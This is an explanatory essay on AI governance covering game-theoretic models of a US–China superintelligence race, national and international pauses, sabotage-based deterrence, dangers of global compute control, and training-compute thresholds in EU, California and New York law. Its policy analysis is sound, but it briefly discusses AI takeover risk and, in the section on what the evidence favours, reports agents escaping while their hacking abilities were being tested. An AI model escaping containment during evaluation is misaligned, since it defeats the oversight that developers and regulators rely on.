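None of the nine areas is a limit on how capable models may become, the kind of rule that rivalry threatens most. An international rule doesn't require a single world body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks at the history of other international regimes and finds both advantages and disadvantages in centralising.

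### A race between two countries

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, imagines two rival countries that can each rush to build superintelligence or go slowly. Each puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, because it trusts its own engineers more. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%.

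To compare the choices, each country also has to put a value on the outcomes. Suppose it gives extinction 0 points, a surviving world that it leads 100, and a surviving world led by its rival 20. A world in which they share power gets 60, halfway between. The expected payoffs for either country are then:

- Neither rushes: 90% × 60 = 54
- It rushes alone: 50% × 100 = 50
- Only its rival rushes: 40% × 20 = 8
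- Both rush, with an equal chance of finishing first: half of 50 plus half of 8 = 29

Each country does better by matching its rival. If the rival goes slowly, the payoff is 54 for going slowly and 50 for rushing. If the rival rushes, it is 8 for going slowly and 29 for rushing. Both countries prefer the outcome in which both go slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. To hold back, each country needs only assurance that the other is holding back too.

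Small changes to the example can turn it into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither rushed.

| Assumptions | Neither rushes | Rush alone | Only rival rushes | Both rush | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 54 | 50 | 8 | 29 | Assurance is enough |
| Rival-led world worth 0, shared world 50 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
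| Extinction risks of only 10%, 15% and 5% | 57 | 90 | 17 | 53.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Both systems must be safe; rival-led world worth 40, shared world 70 | 63 | 50 | 16 | 14 | Going slowly is always better |

In the last row, a race produces two systems, either of which could kill everyone. The chance of surviving both is 50% × 40%, or 20%, so joining a race the rival has started only makes things worse. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility.

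With the original risks, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a country values the rival-led world at less than about 11 points. But the value of the shared world matters just as much. If it stays at 60 when the rival-led world falls to 0, assurance is enough again. This may be why *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) counts Chinese military dominance as no better than losing control of AI but still concludes that the race is a "trust dilemma", its name for a game in which assurance is enough.

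In a real prisoner's dilemma, promises mean little, so an agreement needs penalties strong enough to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, governments can do harm just by announcing that their rival will certainly cheat, because each side then has a reason to rush.

Whether a government would gain from an agreement depends on how much danger it sees. A government that saw none would get 60 points whether both countries rushed or neither did, so an agreement would gain it nothing. If it also expected to win the race, it would lose by signing. Carlsmith warns that such a government would rush whatever anyone else did.

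American politicians talk as though they are in an AI race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission that recommended a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall et al. don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for human-level general AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China can tolerate models one or two years behind America's because it is betting on applications such as robots and drones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story distorts the debate in both countries and hinders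 cooperation.

Chinese companies may be racing to build superintelligence even if their government isn't. Shortly after the Future of Life Institute's statement, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A government that isn't racing may also be unworried about superintelligence because it doesn't expect anyone to build it, and it could change course quickly if an American breakthrough convinced it otherwise.

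### How a lead changes the choice

Suppose one country is well ahead and has a 90% chance of finishing first if both race. In the original example, its rival then gets 12.2 points from racing and 8 from staying out. The rival still does better by racing, but it gains far less than it would in an even contest.

The leader can also pause to work on safety and still finish first, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If each month of safety work cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a leader that is a year ahead and spends nine months of that lead on safety gets 59 points (59% × 100), compared with 54 from a joint slowdown. With only three months to spend, it gets 53 and would prefer the joint slowdown. A big lead therefore makes acting alone safer, but also makes the leader harder to bring into an agreement on equal terms.

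Roussel and colleagues build a fuller model, in which each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two states are evenly matched, each is most tempted to cut corners, and both may race even if they expect it to end badly. When the gap is wider, a leader that fears catastrophe may pause while the follower races on because it sees a small chance to overtake, so a lead doesn't protect a cautious country from a reckless one. Pausing becomes attractive to both if they consider catastrophe bad enough. It also becomes more attractive if the winner would gain less power over the loser, or if neither is sure that superintelligence is possible.

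The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and nobody can measure how much a government fears a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited now but growing as concern rises. In one poll they cite, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a poll of voters is only indirect evidence of what presidents and generals would do.

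### What one country gains by stopping alone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks a national pause would achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up, citing a comparison of countries' models by the firm Artificial Analysis. They expect a pause by America and China alone to last longer, but think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a worldwide halt led by America and China.

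The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful about America acting alone. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that China is four to eight months behind but would take about a year to catch up if America stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lag because Chinese developers use algorithms discovered in America and distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have no better ones to distil, and there would be less for spies to steal.

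These figures imply that copying plays a large role. If China would need twelve months without copying to cover what is now a gap of four to eight months, its own work would account for between a third and two-thirds of its present pace, and American work for the rest.

*America First*, a newsletter article written in response to *Pacing the Frontier*, asks whether America could slow the whole world by slowing itself. There is not much evidence that it could. The article maintains that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has borrowed something from American models, but admits that its evidence is mostly a few social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate. It also points out that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. It calls for measuring how much of a foreign model's ability comes from publicly available American models, which nobody has yet done.

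DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4. At the usual threefold efficiency gain a year, making up that difference would take about three and a half years, yet Chinese models trail by months. Chinese developers must be getting help from American models, using unusually good methods of their own, or both. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses how inventive Chinese researchers have been with far less computing power. Magic's efficiency gains also suggest that followers can make a lot of progress through their own engineering.

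Six months is a fair estimate of the present gap, but Chinese developers would take that long to catch up during a pause only if they kept up their speed with nothing new to copy. Lifland and colleagues ask how fast they would progress without new models to copy, which is the better question, but their answer is a guess. A rough test may be possible soon, because American companies are keeping some of their strongest models from the public. If Chinese progress slows when American releases are delayed, copying matters a great deal.

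It is unclear whether even a year would be enough time to make AI safe. In an illustration by Lifland and colleagues, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all programming to surpassing top experts at nearly everything. A careful American slowdown in that illustration cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while America stays ahead. Scher and colleagues think safety research may need decades, in which case no national pause could last long enough. The two groups therefore disagree more about how much time safety needs than about China. Lifland and colleagues want domestic limits to become international as early as possible, since an international agreement could add years or decades. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their group wants a "verified slowdown" that spreads the most dangerous period of development over perhaps a decade instead of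 one year.

### Starting with national rules

National rules can achieve some of this without a treaty. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because governments already make companies prove that aeroplanes and nuclear plants are safe, and a single country has courts and police to enforce its laws. He suggests banning dangerous AI development until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear standards.

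Rival countries might also adopt similar rules separately. The Carnegie Endowment says China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models, and introduced them without dramatically slowing innovation. That weakens the claim that any regulation means losing the AI race, although registering and testing a model burdens developers much less than stopping development.

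The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in August for preparing at home before any decision to slow down. It proposes 23 measures, including at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, better protection against cyberattacks and research into verification. Limits would apply only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Developers would then move staff and chips to safety research or useful applications of existing models. Most of these measures would be worth having even if the danger proved small. They would also give a government something to offer in later negotiations, but they wouldn't restrain foreign developers in the meantime.

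Companies can also hold back voluntarily. A company with a lead can use some of it to work on safety, and one without a lead can drop out of the race and publish safety research. Neither needs anyone's permission, but the companies that stay in the race remain as dangerous as before.

### Competition and deterrence

Some people think a commanding lead for democracies is safer than a slowdown. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips, action against Chinese distillation, and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It says a large lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar strategy in 2024. In Carlsmith's account of it, a coalition of democracies would gain military superiority through AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

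The payoff example partly supports this view, because a longer lead gives a careful leader more time for safety work. But if the leader keeps rushing, a longer lead doesn't reduce the 50% risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race. The first is that America might lose. The second is that the race might start a war, because governments could hand nuclear decisions to machines to save time, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system, or could misjudge who is stronger, since AI is much harder to count than missiles. The third is that everyone might lose control of the AI. According to an article in Lawfare, coming second could mean annihilation if the winner had unassailable military power and a war broke out. A country that believed this and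 was losing might take desperate measures.

According to Carlsmith, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would have countries restrain each other by sabotaging, or threatening to sabotage, the most advanced AI projects. The three hope that the threat could keep the peace. If sabotage reliably stopped any country that rushed alone, rushing would bring no advantage, and a prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt. Countries would not need to sign an agreement, because the threat would come from existing rivalries.

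Carlsmith thinks this arrangement would be dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail once a country learned to defend its projects. A government would also need to know how far its rival had got, which is difficult because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a better algorithm. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

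Deterrence may work better when it supports an agreement than when it replaces one. Carlsmith suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Lifland and colleagues call a related idea "mutually assured compute destruction". Under an agreement, both sides would at least know where most of the data centres were, so they would be less likely to attack because of a false alarm.

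### The dangers of global control

Rules strong enough to stop every dangerous project would give somebody a lot of power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that whoever controlled the world's computing power could create a permanent authoritarian society. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) had already objected more broadly that strict safety rules would restrict the most powerful AI to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it, and that those groups could become stronger than any state.

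Carlsmith considers concentrated power one of the main dangers of international restraint. A domestic regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but rival countries would find it harder to find a neutral inspector for AI. An international body would need to see secret methods to judge whether America's next model is safe, and America would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass them on. The countries could share all their methods, which would push them towards one joint project, or a dominant country could impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, fewer people would end up controlling the technology. The countries could also ban all further progress so that no one had to approve models, but then they would have no way to resume when a model was safe.

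Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because, without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research, and they propose narrow powers, transparency and control shared among countries. Carlsmith adds independent oversight bodies and sunset clauses, which end the powers on a fixed date unless countries renew them. The reply is convincing if superintelligence is near and would obey its owners. If it is still far off, a control regime would create its own danger to prevent one that might not arrive for decades.

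The danger also depends on what the regime monitors. Carlsmith finds surveillance of researchers much more frightening than surveillance of chips, but rules that cover only chips weaken as algorithms improve. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with 1% would catch up in about four and a half. He thinks a large coalition could still be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous AI for a few years by governing compute, and that these years would be the most valuable for safety research. A halt lasting decades would probably require surveillance of researchers.

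Countries that are behind fear that an agreement would keep them there. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have spoken publicly against "new historical injustices" in AI. Leading countries fear losing their lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up America's technological lead, and Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. Which fear is justified depends on the agreement's terms. If every country has to stop where it is, the leader stays ahead, but if the limit is below the present frontier, the followers can catch up to that limit.

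Poorer countries could lose out under either design. *The LLM Mirage* argues that compute thresholds and chip quotas keep them technologically underdeveloped and dependent on services from richer countries, while companies that own the infrastructure help decide which risks count. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect few poorer countries today, since a run of that size costs about $260 million. But Carlsmith expects compute limits would have to tighten as methods improve, so smaller developers could come under them later. Scher and colleagues would offer member countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That would let people use AI without giving their countries an AI industry of their own.

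Restraint also delays any benefits of advanced AI. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, many people who might have been saved would die during a long pause. Whether a pause is justified depends on how quickly it reduces the risk from AI, even if that risk starts at 99%. Bostrom concludes that a slowdown of more than a few years would rarely be worthwhile.

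Carlsmith repeats the calculation with different numbers. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For someone concerned only with the survival of civilisation, a cut of more than about 0.1 points would be enough. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily make cuts of this size each year for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades. He also objects to demands for near-certain proof of safety before a pause can end, because the other risks continue during the pause.

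A long pause could also end badly. Lifland and colleagues point out that countries might accumulate huge numbers of chips they were not allowed to use to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, they could use all those chips at once, and capability might rise faster than if they had never paused.

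## Legal thresholds based on training compute

A rule for dangerous AI models, national or international, must specify which models it covers. The European Union, California and New York all use a threshold of training compute. They don't ban models above the threshold, but they require developers to test, report on or secure those models more carefully than other developers must.

### A first filter

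Officials can't study every model closely, since Epoch AI's database alone covers more than 3,700. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter. The developer adds up the operations in a training run and compares the total with the threshold. If the total is higher, the developer notifies the regulator, tests the model for dangerous abilities and assesses the risks. Models below the threshold are exempt from these duties. The safeguards a model needs then depend on the test results rather than the compute total. For instance, a developer might have to guard the weights against theft during training, but could relax that precaution if the model turned out to be harmless.

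Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide where to apply closer scrutiny or extra rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it studies a site thoroughly. The EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Counting users is much easier than investigating every website, though having that many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

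A threshold that is too low wastes time on harmless models, and one that is too high misses dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler think a crude measure is acceptable for light duties, but that expensive or permanent duties need a better one. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one.

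### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act covers all general-purpose models but has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The Commission's 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe this as a risk specific to the most advanced models. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The official text still had this threshold on 27 July 2026, after a round of amendments.

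A model can also enter the class without passing 10^25 floating-point operations. Tests may show directly that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission may designate it, sometimes after a warning from a panel of scientists. In deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers factors such as its size, training data and number of users.

Under the Act's preamble, a model's total training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. According to EUbusiness, the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026,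 and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer can rebut the presumption. To do so, according to Technology's Legal Edge, it must use the model's capabilities to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Act doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

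Companies that modify someone else's model usually stay outside these rules. Slaughter and May report that, under an indicative test in the guidelines, a company becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

### The American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies above these thresholds had to notify the government of planned training runs, report how they protected the model weights, and share the results of any red teaming. The order didn't require red teaming, though Heim and Koessler thought a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

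California then put the 10^26 figure into a state law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). The law counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts a training run intended to exceed it, is a "frontier developer". They must publish a short report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

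Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk here means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only these large companies face penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.4% of the cost of renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

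New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered distilled models, which copy a stronger model's abilities into a smaller one, if they cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra. But on 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement modelled on California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The New York State Senate text repeals the original article entirely. The new article uses California's definition of a frontier model and its revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the new version also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

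| Rule | Threshold | Later training counts? | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, and so does making synthetic data | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biology) | Not specified | Notify, report on security and red teaming | Revoked |
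| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | Publish reports, report incidents; large companies also need a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Yes | Similar to California's | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |

### The case for compute

The best argument for basing thresholds on training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text. The usual formula, six operations per weight per token, gives 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Before renting any chips, the company can tell that the EU's stricter rules will apply, and officials can require good security from the first day of training. Tests for dangerous abilities can't give this early warning because they can't be run until a model exists.

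Compute is also a single number that takes little effort to calculate. A company that rents out chips can roughly confirm it from its own records without seeing the developer's code or data. Nobody passes a high threshold by accident, because even 10^25 FLOP costs millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler count this expense as an advantage, since the duties then fall on the companies best able to afford them.

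A training compute threshold is also hard to evade, at least when training methods stay the same. A developer who stays below it by training less ends up with a weaker and so less dangerous model. Benchmark thresholds are easier to evade, because a company can lower its model's score on one test without making the model less useful.

Heim and Koessler admit that training compute is only loosely connected with risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. If each correlation were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, their correlation would be only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. That may be enough to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which ones a company can release.

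They also advise regulators to count only pre-training compute. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and counting it might have required developers to recalculate the total for hundreds of small variants.

### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that thresholds of this kind are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She first points to small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with under 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, as better data and training methods replaced a lot of computation.

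A compute total also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous or safe. Two models can have the same total when only one has had safety training. Giving a model search tools, or enough memory to read a whole biology textbook at once, adds little or nothing to its training compute. Developers could also combine five models, each trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, into one product. Training them would take 2×10^26 FLOP in total, but each model would be below the American threshold.

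The order's biological threshold illustrates Hooker's concern about where to set thresholds. By 2024, one model had already exceeded it sixfold but didn't seem clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training set. Hooker found no government that had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and scaling laws couldn't justify either number because they forecast only loss.

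Most fundamentally, she objects to fixed thresholds. A hospital can use the same cut-off for low birth weight for decades because the distribution of birth weights barely changes, but the relationship between compute and performance changes every year. She would instead examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. The EU already uses a relative threshold for poverty, set at 60% of median income, which rises as people grow richer.

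### What the evidence favours

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, that it shouldn't determine safeguards on its own, and that governments must be able to revise the thresholds. They disagree about whether a crude measure is worth having because it is available early. Hooker's index would be more accurate because it would include test results, but officials wouldn't have it until a model existed. The Hugging Face incident suggests this can be too late, since the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack.

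Training compute can work as a legal threshold even if it ranks models wrongly by capability, depending on where the threshold is set. GPT-4.5 scored well below o3 despite its lower pre-training loss. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4×10^25 FLOP to train and thinks o3 also took more than 10^25, so both would have exceeded the EU's 10^25 threshold.

The 10^26 threshold has done worse. One of Anthropic's founders says most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that. If the figure includes reinforcement learning, California's law requires no report on most of the models that one of the world's leading developers released that year. Anthropic may publish the information anyway, but the threshold would still be failing to identify frontier models.

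Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore training after pre-training has not held up. They expected that improvements made at that stage wouldn't let a model skip several generations of growth in compute, but the jump from GPT-4o to o3 came almost entirely from such improvements. California and New York were right to count this later training toward their compute thresholds.

An advantage of compute thresholds is that developers know how much compute they have used. Lawmakers have listed what counts towards the total, which clears up some of the confusion Hooker described. Outsiders still have to estimate it. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 2×10^26 could easily be below the American threshold.

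The claim that thresholds are hard to evade now looks weak. DeepSeek pre-trained V4 Pro with 9.67×10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold, though later training may have pushed the total above it. There is no sign that DeepSeek was aiming for that number. Magic's second model beat V4 Pro on competition mathematics after pre-training with about 1.6×10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler would call this progress in methods, not evasion, which fairly describes what the engineers were doing. But the threshold still fails to catch a strong model.

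Hooker's worry that thresholds might have no practical effect is also out of date. When she wrote, no deployed model had reached 10^26 FLOP and only a handful had reached 10^25. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22.

The evidence supports using a low compute threshold as an early warning, but it does not support treating 10^26 operations as the point at which models become dangerous. A government that wants the early warning has to set a lower threshold, which means checking more harmless models.

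### Which way the number should move

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes prepared at the governor's request, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the measure as well as the number. SB 53 does less than this, since it requires a state department to recommend updates every year from January 2027 but leaves the legislature to pass them. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a completely new law.

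As methods improve, models need less training compute to reach the same ability, so a regulator worried about a particular ability should lower the threshold. A regulator who wants to study only the newest and least understood models should instead raise it as training runs grow.

The EU's threshold was 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act became law in mid-2024. If training efficiency triples every year, a model would need only a ninth as much compute to reach the same ability by mid-2026, so a threshold tied to a fixed level of ability would fall to 1.1×10^24 FLOP. A threshold tied to the largest training runs, which grow fourfold each year, would rise to 1.6×10^26 FLOP, 144 times higher. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which suggests the higher threshold. Its presumption still applies at 10^25 FLOP, which does not exactly track either a fixed level of ability or the largest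 training runs.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training run grows. For example, it might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided this training compute among large and small runs in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. When they applied the method to the years 2020 to 2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90% ranges.

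| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Brackets show 90% ranges. The first two columns are running totals, so the fairest comparison is between the numbers of new models each year. The median forecasts imply about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the number captured by the relative threshold stays at about 15 a year.

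Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds a similar pattern for the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Its median forecast is 235 models above the threshold by 2030, falling to 61 if investment stalls and rising to 528 if AI spending booms. Both forecasts cover only notable models that have been made public, and neither counts every fine-tuned variant.

The count since then is incomplete. The 33 models that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 fit the forecast for 10^25. Its list has only two models above 10^26, Grok 3 and (speculatively) Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 brings the total to three, the bottom of the forecast range for 2025. No known run in 2026 has been larger than Grok 4's, and none has reached 10^27, although Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that two models would do so by the end of the year. Their forecast of 24 models above 10^26 may therefore prove too high.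 But companies publish little about their training, so the shortfall could also reflect missing information.

The steady workload makes a relative threshold attractive to a small agency, but the threshold releases ever stronger models from scrutiny. A model that can write computer worms doesn't become safer because another company has trained a bigger one. Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train, so a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would have been 5×10^25 in mid-2025. If the largest runs then grew fourfold a year, the threshold would reach 3.2×10^27 by mid-2028. A model trained with 3×10^27 FLOP would be exempt, although it took six times as much compute as the largest known model of 2025 and would benefit from three years of better methods.

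A relative rule suits dangers that appear first at the frontier, such as loss of control, better than dangers that spread as old abilities become cheap. It also makes planning harder, because a developer may not know before training whether a rival's larger run will have raised the threshold. As a partial remedy, Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold every three months using the largest model at that date. Another difficulty with Hooker's percentile is deciding which models to rank. Epoch AI's projections for 2025 range from 61 to 88 notable models, so the top 5% to 10% would be between three and nine. Including every small variant on Hugging Face would make the number far larger.

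### One model under every rule

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP. It uses another 1×10^24 to generate synthetic data and 5×10^24 for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.4×10^25. It then lets the model reason at length, using a hundred times as much computation per answer. The model outperforms rivals that had much more pre-training.

In the EU, pre-training alone would leave the model below the compute threshold, but the later work brings the total above it. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the other duties unless it can rebut the presumption. With only 5×10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would have been 9.5×10^24 and the presumption wouldn't apply. The Commission could still act on test results or designate the model, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

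California and New York would require nothing in either case, because the model has used only about an eighth of their laws' compute threshold, even counting all its reinforcement learning, and those laws have no equivalent of the EU's designation. The revoked federal order would not have covered the model either.

If the company made every stage ten times larger, pre-training would take 8×10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning 5×10^25. The model would then pass the two states' threshold of 10^26, but only because their laws count both stages. It would still be exempt if the laws counted pre-training alone, as Heim and Koessler advise.

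The computation a model uses to reason through an answer does not count toward any of these thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold and the former US federal threshold do not mention inference, and that the definitions in California and New York cover only training. In one of its examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning longer and trying many answers. The EU does count inference that a company uses to make training data, but not inference used to serve paying customers.

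The legal outcome also changes if two companies split the training. If a second company took the finished base model and added all 5×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it would become responsible for the new model in the EU, because it would have used more than a third of the original compute. In California, the larger version might not be covered at all. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that person has used, and neither company would have used 10^26 FLOP on its own.

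OpenAI's o3 may have been a real case of this kind, though it predates the state laws. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8×10^25 FLOP and thinks OpenAI probably built o3 on a base model at least as capable. If that base model took the same amount of compute, OpenAI would have had to use another 6.2×10^25 FLOP on later training, 1.6 times the original run, before California's definition covered o3.

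### Growth in coverage

A fixed threshold covers more models over time without any new decision by lawmakers, though the number grows more slowly than many people fear. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the yearly number of new models above 10^25 FLOP slightly more than doubles between 2025 and 2028, while the largest training runs would grow 64-fold at the usual rate. If a careful review took ten months of one specialist's time, the EU would need about 18 reviewers for the new models of 2025 and 40 for those of 2028. Any large government could afford that many, but setting a threshold does not fund or hire them.

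Training compute beyond the threshold does not make the duties stricter. Under the EU's Act, the provider of a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP has the same basic obligations as the provider of one trained with 10^28. Governance scales with capability only if the tests applied after the compute threshold lead to stronger safeguards for more capable models. Heim and Koessler hoped that the EU's codes of practice would do this. California leaves it mostly to the companies, which must explain in their frameworks how they define dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them. The state can penalise a large company for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum for how strict that framework must be.

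## Limits based on capability, loss or research effort

Companies' safety frameworks mostly depend on what a model can do in tests, not on how much compute went into it. In late 2026, others proposed limits on pre-training loss, on the share of compute a company devotes to research, and on any company above a certain size.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold commits a developer to having certain safeguards ready before it goes further if tests show that its model can do a specified dangerous thing. Developers name these abilities in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A typical one is helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. To test for it, a developer might ask novices to act out the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success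 rate. The safeguards depend on the result, as when OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

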